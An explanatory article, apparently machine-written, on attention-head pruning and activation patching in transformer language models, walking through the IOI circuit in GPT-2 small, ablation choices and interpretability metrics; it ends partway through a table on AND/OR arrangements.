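# Attention-Head Pruning and Activation Patching: Locating Layers That Work Together in Language Models

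## What there is to locate: heads, layers and the connections between them

Attention-head pruning and activation patching are experimental methods for finding which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. In pruning, a researcher removes attention heads, the units that carry information from one word of a text to another, and measures how much worse the model performs. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt while replacing a chosen internal value with the value from a contrasting prompt. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into steps a person can follow. Both usually give one score per component, but many behaviours come from several components working in sequence, sometimes many layers apart. How well the scores capture such a sequence depends on how the parts of a transformer,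 the architecture of most current language models, exchange information.

### The residual stream

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, remains a common test case for this work because researchers can study its heads individually. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token position by a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve layers then modify these vectors in turn. Each layer contains 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. After layer 11, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

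No layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its own output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any layer and position, the stream is exactly this sum:

residual stream = token embedding + position embedding + outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers

An attention head uses four matrices, Q, K, V and O. Take a destination token whose stream holds the vector d, and a source token (an earlier one, or the destination itself) whose stream holds s. The head computes a query, Qd, and a key, Ks, and their dot product sets the attention score for that source. A softmax function turns the scores of all the sources into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors, Vs, with those weights, multiplies the result by O and adds it to the stream at the destination.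 Q and K determine where information comes from, and V and O determine what information moves. Queries, keys and values in GPT-2 small have only 64 dimensions each, so a head responds to a small part of the stream. The 12 heads in each layer run in parallel on the same input, so none can use another's output.

An MLP layer processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes the dot product of the residual stream at that position with one fixed direction, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a second fixed direction, scaled by the result, to the stream.

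Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a head in layer 9 can use the output of a head in layer 2. Suppose head 2.2 adds a vector u at some position. Layers 3 to 8 add other vectors, but u stays in the total unless one of them adds something close to −u. When the layer 9 head multiplies the stream by Q, the product contains the term Qu, even though no component in between has passed u along. (A normalisation step rescales the stream before each reading, which changes the size of all the terms together.) Elhage and colleagues describe this direct connection with "virtual weights", the product of the later layer's input matrix and the earlier layer's output matrix, which can be calculated for two layers any distance apart.

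Such long jumps appear to be common. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used GPT-2 small's weights to compute how closely each head's output directions align with the input directions of every later head. Of 28,512 candidate links, Wang selected 1,051 as exceptionally strong. The median selected link spans five layers, compared with four for the candidate pairs. Wang judged each link against others of the same span, so this difference does not show that distant links are stronger in absolute terms. The weights also show only which channels the model could use, and finding out whether it uses them on a particular prompt requires an experiment.

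### Queries, keys and values

An earlier head can affect a later head through any of three inputs. If the earlier head wrote to the destination token, the later head's Q matrix may read that output, which changes which source tokens the later head attends to. Elhage and colleagues call this query composition. If the earlier head wrote to a source token, the later head's K matrix may read the output, which changes how much attention that token receives (key composition). If the V matrix reads it instead, the attention weights stay the same but the content that the later head moves changes (value composition).

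Two heads joined through values behave much like a single "virtual" head, since their combined effect is still to move information. Their attention patterns multiply together, as do their value and output matrices. Composition through queries or keys can't be simplified this way. It changes where the later head attends, which lets a deep model carry out searches that no single head could perform.

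The best-known example is the induction head, which relies on key composition. Given a text of the form A B … A, it raises the probability that B comes next. A previous-token head in an earlier layer first copies information about A into the stream at B. When A occurs again, the induction head's query matches that information, so the head attends to B and increases B's logit. The mechanism therefore needs two attention layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens: prefix matching (attention to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one) and copying. In GPT-2 small, Wang found that previous-token head 4.11 has the strongest key-side link into each of the five induction heads.

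### Two meanings of "interacting"

Researchers say that two components interact when one reads the other's output, or when the effect of one depends on the state of the other. "Connection" fits the first case and "non-additivity" the second, and neither implies the other.

A toy model can arrange two components, A and B, in a chain or in parallel. In the chain, A writes 1, B doubles it and writes 2, and the model outputs their sum. In the parallel arrangement, A and B sit in the same layer, each writes 1, and a later step outputs the larger of the two numbers. An experimenter switches off one component at a time by setting its output to zero, while holding the other at its normal value.

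| Setting | Chain: output is A + B | Parallel pair: output is the larger of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| A off, B held | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 |
| B off, A held | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 |

In the chain, the separate losses are 1 and 2 and the joint loss is 3, so the effects add up even though B takes all its input from A. In the parallel pair, neither component receives input from the other, yet the separate losses are both 0 and the joint loss is 1.

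The chain looks additive only because the experimenter held B at 2 while switching A off. If B had been free to change, it would have dropped to zero along with A, and the loss from switching A off would have been 3. The separate losses would then sum to 5 against a joint loss of 3, because the route from A through B would be counted twice. A researcher who finds that the separate losses don't sum to the joint loss may therefore have found a connection between the components, a real dependence of one component's effect on the other's state, or both.

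Connected components can also have additive effects in working transformers, at least in artificial ones. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examined 129 small programs that a tool named Tracr had compiled into transformer weights. In 99 of them, no tested component's effect depended on what the rest of the model was carrying. In the other 30, the same was true in nearly half of the cases where changing the component changed the output. This is because Tracr gives each program variable its own private directions in the stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Trained models lack this separation. Softmax, the nonlinear neurons and the normalisation step all combine signals from many sources, and each can make one component's effect depend on another's.

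A list of separate scores cannot represent that dependence. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) points out that if the output contains a product of two components' activations, rescaling their individual effects cannot reproduce it. Causal statistics formalizes the distinction in VanderWeele's four-way scheme, which splits an effect into parts due to mediation only, interaction only, both, and neither. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out this scheme.

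### The IOI task

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object. Completing such sentences is called indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a dataset of these sentences from 15 templates and 100 English first names. They set out to find the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes them, meaning the subset of components, with their connections, that carries out the task.

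Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Zero means the model scores Mary and John equally, and a negative value means it scores John higher. Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task to study the model's errors, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Different scoring probably explains much of the gap between 99.3% and 79.7%, since the logit difference compares only the two names and leaves out every other word the model might rank first.

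### One sentence through the circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, using a form of patching to find which heads fed the ones they had already identified. They found 26 heads in seven roles. From input to output, the heads process the sentence about Mary and John as follows.

Previous-token heads in layers 2 and 4 attend from "went" to the token before it, the first "John", and record that token's identity at "went". Duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 attend from the second "John" to the first and record the first one's position. Induction heads in layers 5 and 6 also detect the repeated name, but they attend from the second "John" to "went", because the previous-token heads have altered the keys there. An induction head would ordinarily promote "went" as the next word, but in this circuit its output indicates where the first "John" is and that the name has occurred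 twice.

All of this information is now at the second "John", but the model makes its prediction at "to". Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for the subject, John) attend from "to" to the second "John", pick up the information through their values, and add it to the stream at "to". There it enters the queries of the name movers, three heads in layers 9 and 10, and lowers their attention to "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59, and copy that name into the output.

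| Role | Heads | Active at | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | values or keys of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | values or keys of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | queries of the name movers |
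| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | logits |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | logits, with the sign reversed |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | logits, mainly when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested what the S-inhibition heads transmit by replacing their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the position information while keeping the original name lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Keeping the original position information but using a random name lowered it only to 2.45. The circuit therefore depends more on where the repeated name stood than on which name it was. Reversing both the position and name information gave −3.16, nearly as strong a preference for John as the model normally has for Mary.

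Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, traced one path of this circuit through the weights, from duplicate-token head 3.0 through the values of S-inhibition head 7.9 to the queries of name mover 9.9. Each link uses only one or two of the 768 available directions. Deleting the most closely aligned direction from one S-inhibition head generally cut the name mover's preference for attending to the right name by 7–14%. The link from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads did not reduce to so few directions.

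Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers out of the circuit and let them run as normal while studying the heads. When they removed the first MLP layer, the logit difference changed sign, but removing any one of the other eleven had little effect. Removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so testing them only one at a time would wrongly suggest that the task hardly needs them.

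### Three standards for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of whether the 26 heads are the mechanism, since having plausible roles does not establish that they are. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is that of the circuit alone. They obtained F(C) by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names.

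Faithfulness requires the circuit to reproduce the behaviour by itself, so that the gap between F(M) and F(C) is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's score of 3.56. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured 3.484 for the model and 3.119 for the circuit, a ratio of 0.895. They then tried sentences in which Mary's name also occurs twice. The model still gave the right name the higher logit, by 2.118, so it does not simply discard repeated names, which would have left it with none to output. The isolated circuit scored higher than the model on these sentences, at 2.722, because the averaging had cut the routes by which Mary's second mention would have interfered. A ratio above one is also a failure of faithfulness, and a circuit that is faithful on one kind of sentence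 may not be on another.

A circuit is complete if it performs about as well as the full model when the same components are removed from both. Suppose a model contains two identical chains of components and answers correctly whenever either of them works. A circuit consisting of one chain is perfectly faithful, but if that chain is removed, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly using the other. Formally, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K) for every subset K of the circuit. The circuit's 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. Removing random subsets, or all the heads in a given role, produced small gaps. A greedy search, which adds to K whichever head widens the gap most, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by this standard. One of the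 sets it found combined name movers 9.6 and 9.9, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8, and previous-token head 2.2, a mixture of roles from layer 2 to layer 9 that nobody has explained. A simpler version of the circuit, without the negative and backup heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but its incompleteness showed up even with random subsets, so a good faithfulness score is little evidence of completeness.

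Minimality requires that, for each component v in the circuit, there is some set K of other components such that removing v after K makes a clear difference. K has to be removed first because redundant heads can compensate for one another. For example, with previous-token head 2.2 already removed, removing 4.11 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 2.28 to 1.31. Some heads only narrowly meet this requirement. For backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the best available K gives a change from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the model's score.

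All three tests use a single task, so a circuit can satisfy them and still consist of general-purpose parts, as this one seems to. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and found that 25 of its 32 most important heads also served a task about naming the colours of objects. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds two measures. "Kill" is the performance that a model loses on the task when a researcher patches the circuit, and "net" is kill minus the damage that the same patch does to other tasks.

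## Removing heads: the procedure, the choices and what the scores mean

Every test of the IOI circuit involved switching heads off, and a head's score depends on how the researcher does it. Ablating a single head takes four steps.

1. Choose a set of prompts and a metric, such as the average logit difference on IOI sentences, and record its value for the intact model.
2. Replace the head's output with an uninformative value just before the head adds it to the residual stream.
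3. Run all the later layers on the altered stream and record how far the metric falls.
4. Restore the head and repeat with the next one.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. The researcher usually multiplies the head's output by a gate, ξ, which is 1 for a working head and 0 for a removed one. Testing every head separately takes one evaluation per head, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, so GPT-2 small needs 144 and Llama-3.1-8B needs 1,024. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for ablating every head grows as the parameter count to the power 1.33, because a larger model has more heads and each run also takes more compute. They ran over 50,000 ablations, many on snapshots from different points in training, but only on models with one to six layers.

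### What to put in the head's place

Researchers commonly replace a head's output with zero, its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or the head's output on another randomly chosen prompt (resample ablation). All three remove the information that the head carried about the current prompt, and each may also do other damage. Two toy models show how this damage can occur.

In the first, a head writes 10 + s, where s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a later step subtracts 10 and outputs s. In the second, the head writes s and the later step squares it, so the output is always 1. The table gives the average squared error that each replacement causes.

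| Replacement | Later step subtracts 10 | Later step squares |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Value from another prompt | 2 | 0 |
| Best possible constant | 1 | 0 |

In the first model, losing s causes an unavoidable error of 1. Zero ablation adds 100 because it also deletes the constant 10, which the later step requires but which carries no information about the prompt. Resampling adds 1 because it supplies the wrong sign half the time. In the second model, the head's signal is irrelevant, but mean ablation still causes an error because it replaces the head's output with 0, a value the head never produces.

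Trained models have the same problems. Zeroing a head removes any constant offset that later layers have adapted to, and it changes the length of the stream vector, which the normalisation step then rescales. Mean ablation keeps the offset and is less likely to produce activations that never occur in normal operation, but it also keeps whatever the prompts have in common. On IOI sentences, that could include a signal that the next word should be a name, so a head that supplies this signal on every prompt may seem to do nothing.

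With resampling, the replacement is a real output of the head, but it carries information about the wrong sentence. An S-inhibition head's output may be replaced with one from a sentence in which the repeated name stood in the other position. When Wang and colleagues deliberately reversed that position signal, the logit difference fell below zero, which is worse than having no signal. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) instead substitutes the output of another, randomly chosen head. This avoids leaving the output blank, but the substitute may write in directions that later layers use for something else.

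Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of information about the prompt "deletion" and the damage from misleading replacements "spoofing". To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the output of a component A with the constant that does the least harm:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with A set to a, M)

Here M is the intact model and L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from M's. There is no formula for a\*, so the search starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower expected loss than a\*. Resampling, for example, draws its replacement at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, none of which is lower than the loss from a\*.

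Li and Janson compared the methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, covering both attention heads and MLP layers. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By their reasoning, spoofing accounted for most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods.

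Li and Janson chose the constant to make the scores low, so low scores alone are not evidence for the method. Better evidence is that optimal ablation ranks components much as counterfactual ablation does, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. Its rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. However, counterfactual ablation is only a reference point, and an optimal constant fitted to IOI sentences can preserve information those sentences share, just as the mean does.

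Zero ablation is still useful in some cases. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studied models trained for step-by-step reasoning and found that the practical versions of mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. It recommends mean ablation for controlled tasks such as IOI, where researchers can assemble closely matched prompts to average over, which they can't do for open-ended mathematics problems.

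### Which routes the removal cuts

A head's total effect is the change in the metric when a researcher removes the head and lets every later layer recompute its output. Its direct effect is the change when the researcher holds all later components at their original outputs, so that only the head's own contribution to the final sum disappears. In the chain from the previous section, where B doubles what A writes, A has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 3.

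A researcher can measure a head's direct effect without a second run by multiplying the head's output by the final matrix, with the normalisation scale held fixed. This gives the head's contribution to each logit. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales each component's direct contribution to the logits in one experiment and ablates the component in another. Ablation also removes the component's influence on all later layers.

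An early head's direct and total effects can differ completely. In the IOI circuit, previous-token head 2.2 acts at "went", while the prediction comes from the residual stream at "to". Its output at "went" can reach the prediction only if later heads carry it to that position, so that output's direct effect is exactly zero, however much the circuit depends on it.

In their "full" ablation, Olsson and colleagues set a head's output to zero and let the queries, keys and values of every later head change. Their pattern-preserving ablation needs two runs. In the first, they leave the model intact and save every head's attention weights. In the second, they set the chosen head's output to zero and force all the other heads to use the saved weights. The removal can then change what later heads copy, but not where they attend.

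In a model without MLP layers, each head is a linear operation if the attention patterns are held fixed. Removing a head is then equivalent to subtracting from the logits every term that passes through it, apart from the final rescaling.

The drawback of pattern-preserving ablation is that it hides any head that works by changing where another head attends. S-inhibition heads affect the IOI answer by changing the name movers' queries. With saved patterns, the name movers would still attend mainly to "Mary", so removing the S-inhibition heads should have little effect. Previous-token heads should also seem unimportant, because they act by changing the induction heads' keys. Duplicate-token and induction heads pass information partly through values, but they should be missed too, because the S-inhibition heads that receive it can no longer redirect the name movers. The method should therefore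 find the heads that write to the logits and miss most of the steps before them.

The choice between the two kinds of ablation matters more for some behaviours than for others. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) tried both and got similar results. When a researcher doesn't yet understand the mechanism, full ablation is safer because it doesn't exclude any route by which the head could affect the output.

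### From one head to many

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, the first large study of head removal, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) found that very few heads mattered individually. They tested an English–French translation model and BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation.

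"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" zeroed each of the encoder's 96 heads in turn and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The intact model scored 36.05. Only eight removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the score. The largest drop was 0.53. The significance threshold was p < 0.01, so chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests.

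Michel and colleagues then kept only the best head in a layer and removed the others. This did little harm in most layers, and BERT's performance did not drop significantly for any layer. The main exception was the last decoder layer that attends to the encoder's output, where the translation model lost 13.56 BLEU points.

These experiments altered one layer at a time. Pruning has a different aim: it removes heads cumulatively from the whole model to find how many can go while performance holds up. BERT's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test. Researchers rank the heads once and remove the lowest-ranked first, search greedily and rescore as they go, or train a mask that selects the heads to keep.

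Michel and colleagues ranked heads by a gradient importance score:

I = average over the data of |∂L/∂ξ|

Here L is the model's loss and ξ is the head's gate. The derivative measures how fast the loss would change if the head were turned down slightly in the intact model. By the chain rule, it equals the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, so one forward and one backward pass per example give the scores of all heads. Taking absolute values keeps examples where the head helps from cancelling those where it hurts. If the loss changed in proportion to ξ, the derivative would give the exact effect of removing the head. In practice, it describes only the effect of a small change while every other head is working.

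Pruning in this order removed about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably fell, and pruning further made it fall sharply. Michel and colleagues also tried ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone, but that order did worse. An exact score for removing one head can be a poor guide to removing many together, because it is measured with all the other heads still in place.

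Greedy methods deal with this by measuring again after each round. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) ranks heads by how much their removal raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Rescoring after every removal would take too much computation, so the method removes as many heads as one layer contains before measuring again. In many current models, several query heads share one key head and one value head, and the method removes each such group as a unit. Its scores therefore can't show which query heads within a group are useful and which are idle.

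### Letting training choose the heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used a learned mask. They took a trained English–Russian translation model with 48 encoder heads, gave each head a gate g, and continued training with this objective:

translation loss + λ × (sum over heads of the probability that g is not zero)

The second term is the expected number of open gates, and a larger λ closes more of them. A plain count of open gates has no useful gradient, so Voita and colleagues made each gate a random variable that can equal exactly 0 or 1, and let training adjust the probabilities. By the end of training, nearly every gate was fully open or fully closed, so they could delete the heads whose gates were closed.

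Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU on news and similar text. On film subtitles, removing 44 lowered it by 0.25. Before pruning, some heads attended to a neighbouring word, some followed grammatical relations such as verb to object, and one attended to rare words. All of these functions were still present when 17 heads remained.

However, some of the surviving heads had not originally performed these functions. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's other weights during pruning and saw functions "drift" between heads, with some neighbouring-word heads beginning to follow grammatical relations as well. They held the decoder's weights fixed to stop functions from moving there. The result shows how few heads a retrained encoder needs, which may be far fewer than the original encoder used.

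They also pruned all three kinds of attention in the model together. The pruned model matched the full model's score of 29.6 with 75 of the 144 heads. This is a much larger reduction than Michel and colleagues achieved without retraining, although the two translation models differ in size and language, so retraining may not explain the whole difference. With only 26 heads left, the pruned model scored 28.90, while a model they trained from scratch with the same 26 heads scored 28.41. Heads that a trained model no longer needs may therefore have helped it learn.

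Later work prevents this drift by fitting gates to a model whose weights stay fixed. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) did so for four Llama 3 models, and *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) describes the same scheme. The scheme fits two sets of gates, one pushed towards closing and the other towards staying open. A head is "facilitating" if its gate stays open despite the push to close, "interfering" if its gate closes despite the push to stay open, and "irrelevant" if its gate follows the push in both cases. As a check, *Causal Head Gating* switched heads off in order of their scores. Removing facilitating heads made the right answer less probable, removing interfering heads made it more probable, and removing irrelevant heads had almost no effect.

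### Head pruning on current models

How heads are ranked can matter more than how many are removed. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) compared several rankings without retraining. On LLaMA-3-8B, pruning 12.5% of the heads gave a perplexity of 11.1 when heads were ranked by gradients, 20.4 when they were ranked by unusually large weights, and 1,608 when the ranking combined weights with activation sizes. With the gradient ranking, perplexity rose to 17.7 at 25% of heads and 47.9 at 50%. On OPT-6.7B, however, the ranking by weights gave a lower perplexity than the gradient ranking at the lowest pruning level (18.5 against 28.5). The percentage of heads that "can be removed" therefore depends partly on the method used to choose them.

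When Dewage and colleagues used the gradient ranking to prune Mistral-7B, perplexity was 93.6 with 12.5% of the heads removed and 13.3 with 25% removed. This looks impossible if heads have separate, additive effects. The larger set should contain the smaller one, so either the extra removals undid most of the damage or one of the figures is an accident. They used a single random seed, so both explanations remain possible.

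Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, ranked heads by how much attention they give to the marker at the start of the text. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, and many heads then put most of their weight on this marker. Removing such heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Sok and colleagues then removed 12.5% of Qwen3-4B's heads together. Its average score on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 0.649 to 0.643, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must work through in writing, fell from 0.861 to 0.317.

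### Why a removable head may still be in use

The Qwen3-4B result shows how a coarse metric can make heads look useless. A small error in any step of a written solution can make the final answer wrong, whereas a multiple-choice test needs only one correct token. The size of the effect varies between models. Gemma-3-12B's GSM8K accuracy fell only from 0.715 to 0.667 with the same proportion of heads pruned.

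Average loss on general text can be an even coarser measure. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed four heads from the first layer of a transformer and measured the model's accuracy on a specific task and its general loss.

| Heads removed | Task accuracy | General loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 1.712 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 1.740 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 1.715 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 1.725 |
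| All four | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads from the same layer | 0.847 | 1.802 |

Removing the four heads destroyed the model's ability to do the task, while removing four others left it intact. General loss rose by similar amounts both times, so a researcher looking only at general loss would have little reason to single out either set.

The table also shows heads compensating for one another. The four separate drops in accuracy add up to 0.366, but removing the heads together lowers it by 0.692. Three of the four look minor when tested alone. The same thing happens with induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave the model prompts with ten examples of a pattern to recognise. Removing one induction head had little effect, but removing three or more cut recall by about 75%.

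Removing one head may have little effect because another head does similar work, or because an MLP layer takes input from both and needs only one of them. Olsson and colleagues add that the normalisation before the logits scales up whatever remains in the residual stream, which can mask the loss of one of several similar heads. Sometimes other heads also behave differently after the removal. In all these cases, the single-head score is low even though the head was contributing before its removal.

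A head may also seem unimportant because the test data doesn't require it. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B in which the effect of zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for computer code. A researcher who tested only on Wikipedia could have pruned a head that the model uses to process code. In their own study of 14 models, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose which heads to remove separately for each input, mostly by looking for unusually small outputs. On average, they could zero 12% of the heads and keep MMLU accuracy within one percentage point. This does not mean that 12% of the heads are permanently idle, because the selected heads change from input to input.

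Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head tests on text from a different source, which gives some check on whether the results depend on the dataset. For both models, the effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5. The heads that mattered most on one dataset tended to matter on the other, but a correlation of that size allows many exceptions.

Some metrics can even improve when removing a head damages the model. Olsson and colleagues scored in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Removing most heads other than induction heads raised this score. They attribute the rise to the damaged model becoming worse at ordinary prediction, which left more errors for the induction heads to correct later in the text. The logit difference on the IOI task has a different problem, because a head that raised the logits of "Mary" and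 "John" equally would score zero, even if the model needed that head to answer with a name at all.

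## Activation patching: contrasting prompts, direction and metric

Ablating a head removes everything it carried about the prompt, including facts unrelated to the behaviour under study. Activation patching lets a researcher choose which fact to change. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Its activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Replacing an activation with its value from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while using the value from an Italian version of the original sentence changes the language and keeps the landmark. A component can matter in one experiment and have no effect in the other.

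### One patch, step by step

The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, applies the procedure to the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The steps for one pair of sentences are as follows.

1. Write two matched prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". Both have 15 tokens, counting a marker at the start, so their positions line up.
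2. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations of the clean run. Record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" each time. It is 3.34 on the clean prompt and −3.20 on the corrupted one.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again. At the chosen component and token position, overwrite the activation with the saved clean value, then let all later layers recompute.
4. Convert the new logit difference into a score:

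   score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

5. Repeat with the next component or position.

The denominator here is 3.34 − (−3.20) = 6.54. A patch that brought the logit difference up to 1 would score (1 + 3.20) / 6.54 = 0.64. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can also be below 0 or above 1.

Results from a single pair of sentences can be misleading, because the model is biased toward some answers for reasons unrelated to the task. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that a bias in GPT-2 small raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", regardless of the sentence. The demo therefore uses four pairs of sentences in both directions, so that each prompt serves once as clean and once as corrupted and such biases cancel. The average logit difference is 3.55 on clean prompts and −3.55 on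 corrupted ones.

The demo first patches the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time, which takes 180 patches for 12 layers and 15 positions. In the early layers, restoring the stream at the second name recovers nearly all of the clean behaviour. In layers 7 and 8, the effect shifts to the final "to", which fits the S-inhibition heads' role of carrying information between those two positions. Patching individual heads at all positions at once then identifies heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9; S-inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; name mover 9.9; and negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10.

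A researcher can also patch only part of a head. When the demo restores just the value vectors, the S-inhibition heads still matter but the earlier and later ones don't. When it restores just the attention patterns, the result is the reverse. The circuit predicts this for the name movers, because both prompts have the same names in the first clause. A name mover therefore has the same content available in both runs and differs only in where it attends.

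Patching positions before the second name has no effect in these experiments. The two prompts are identical up to that point, and GPT-2 tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the activations there are identical too. The experiments therefore miss part of the circuit. The previous-token heads act just after the first mention of the repeated name, where patching replaces a vector with an identical one. The score is zero even though later heads depend on that vector.

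Nanda adds that the map of layers and positions shows where information about the second name is, but not what the model does with it. Heads in layers 7 and 8 might move the information that a name is repeated, or they might move the name itself to the token "to", where a later head could compare it with the earlier names. Both mechanisms would produce the same map.

### Where patching and ablation meet

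The procedure above is denoising, because it inserts clean activations into the corrupted run. In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt, inserts an activation from the corrupted run and measures how much the behaviour degrades.

Noising is a form of ablation. If the inserted activation comes from a randomly chosen prompt, noising is the same as resample ablation. If it comes from a matched prompt, noising is the counterfactual ablation that Li and Janson used as their reference point. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe zero and mean ablation as patches, which insert zeros or a dataset average instead of an activation from a single prompt. So "removing" a component and "patching" it often differ only in what the researcher inserts.

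Replacements differ in how much they hold constant. Swapping the second name still leaves one name occurring twice, whereas a replacement from a sentence with three different names removes the repetition. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the repetition, and with it some of the information they meant to remove.

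Patching also differs from the usual ablations in direction, since none of them is a counterpart to denoising, which tests what one component can restore when the rest of the model is processing the wrong prompt. The difference in token position is mostly a matter of habit. Pruning removes a head at every position, while patching often targets one, but researchers can also ablate a head at a single position. Wang and colleagues did so, and their 26 heads make up only 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

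### What each direction finds

Suppose a component C takes input from two earlier components, A and B, neither of which feeds the other. C may need both inputs to produce the right answer (an AND arrangement), or either one may be enough (OR).

| A | B | AND | OR | How an experimenter gets here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Right | Right | Clean run |
| Corrupted | Clean | Wrong | Right | Noise A, or denoise B |
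| Clean | Corrupted | Wrong | Right | Noise B, or denoise A |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Wrong | Wrong | Corrupted run |

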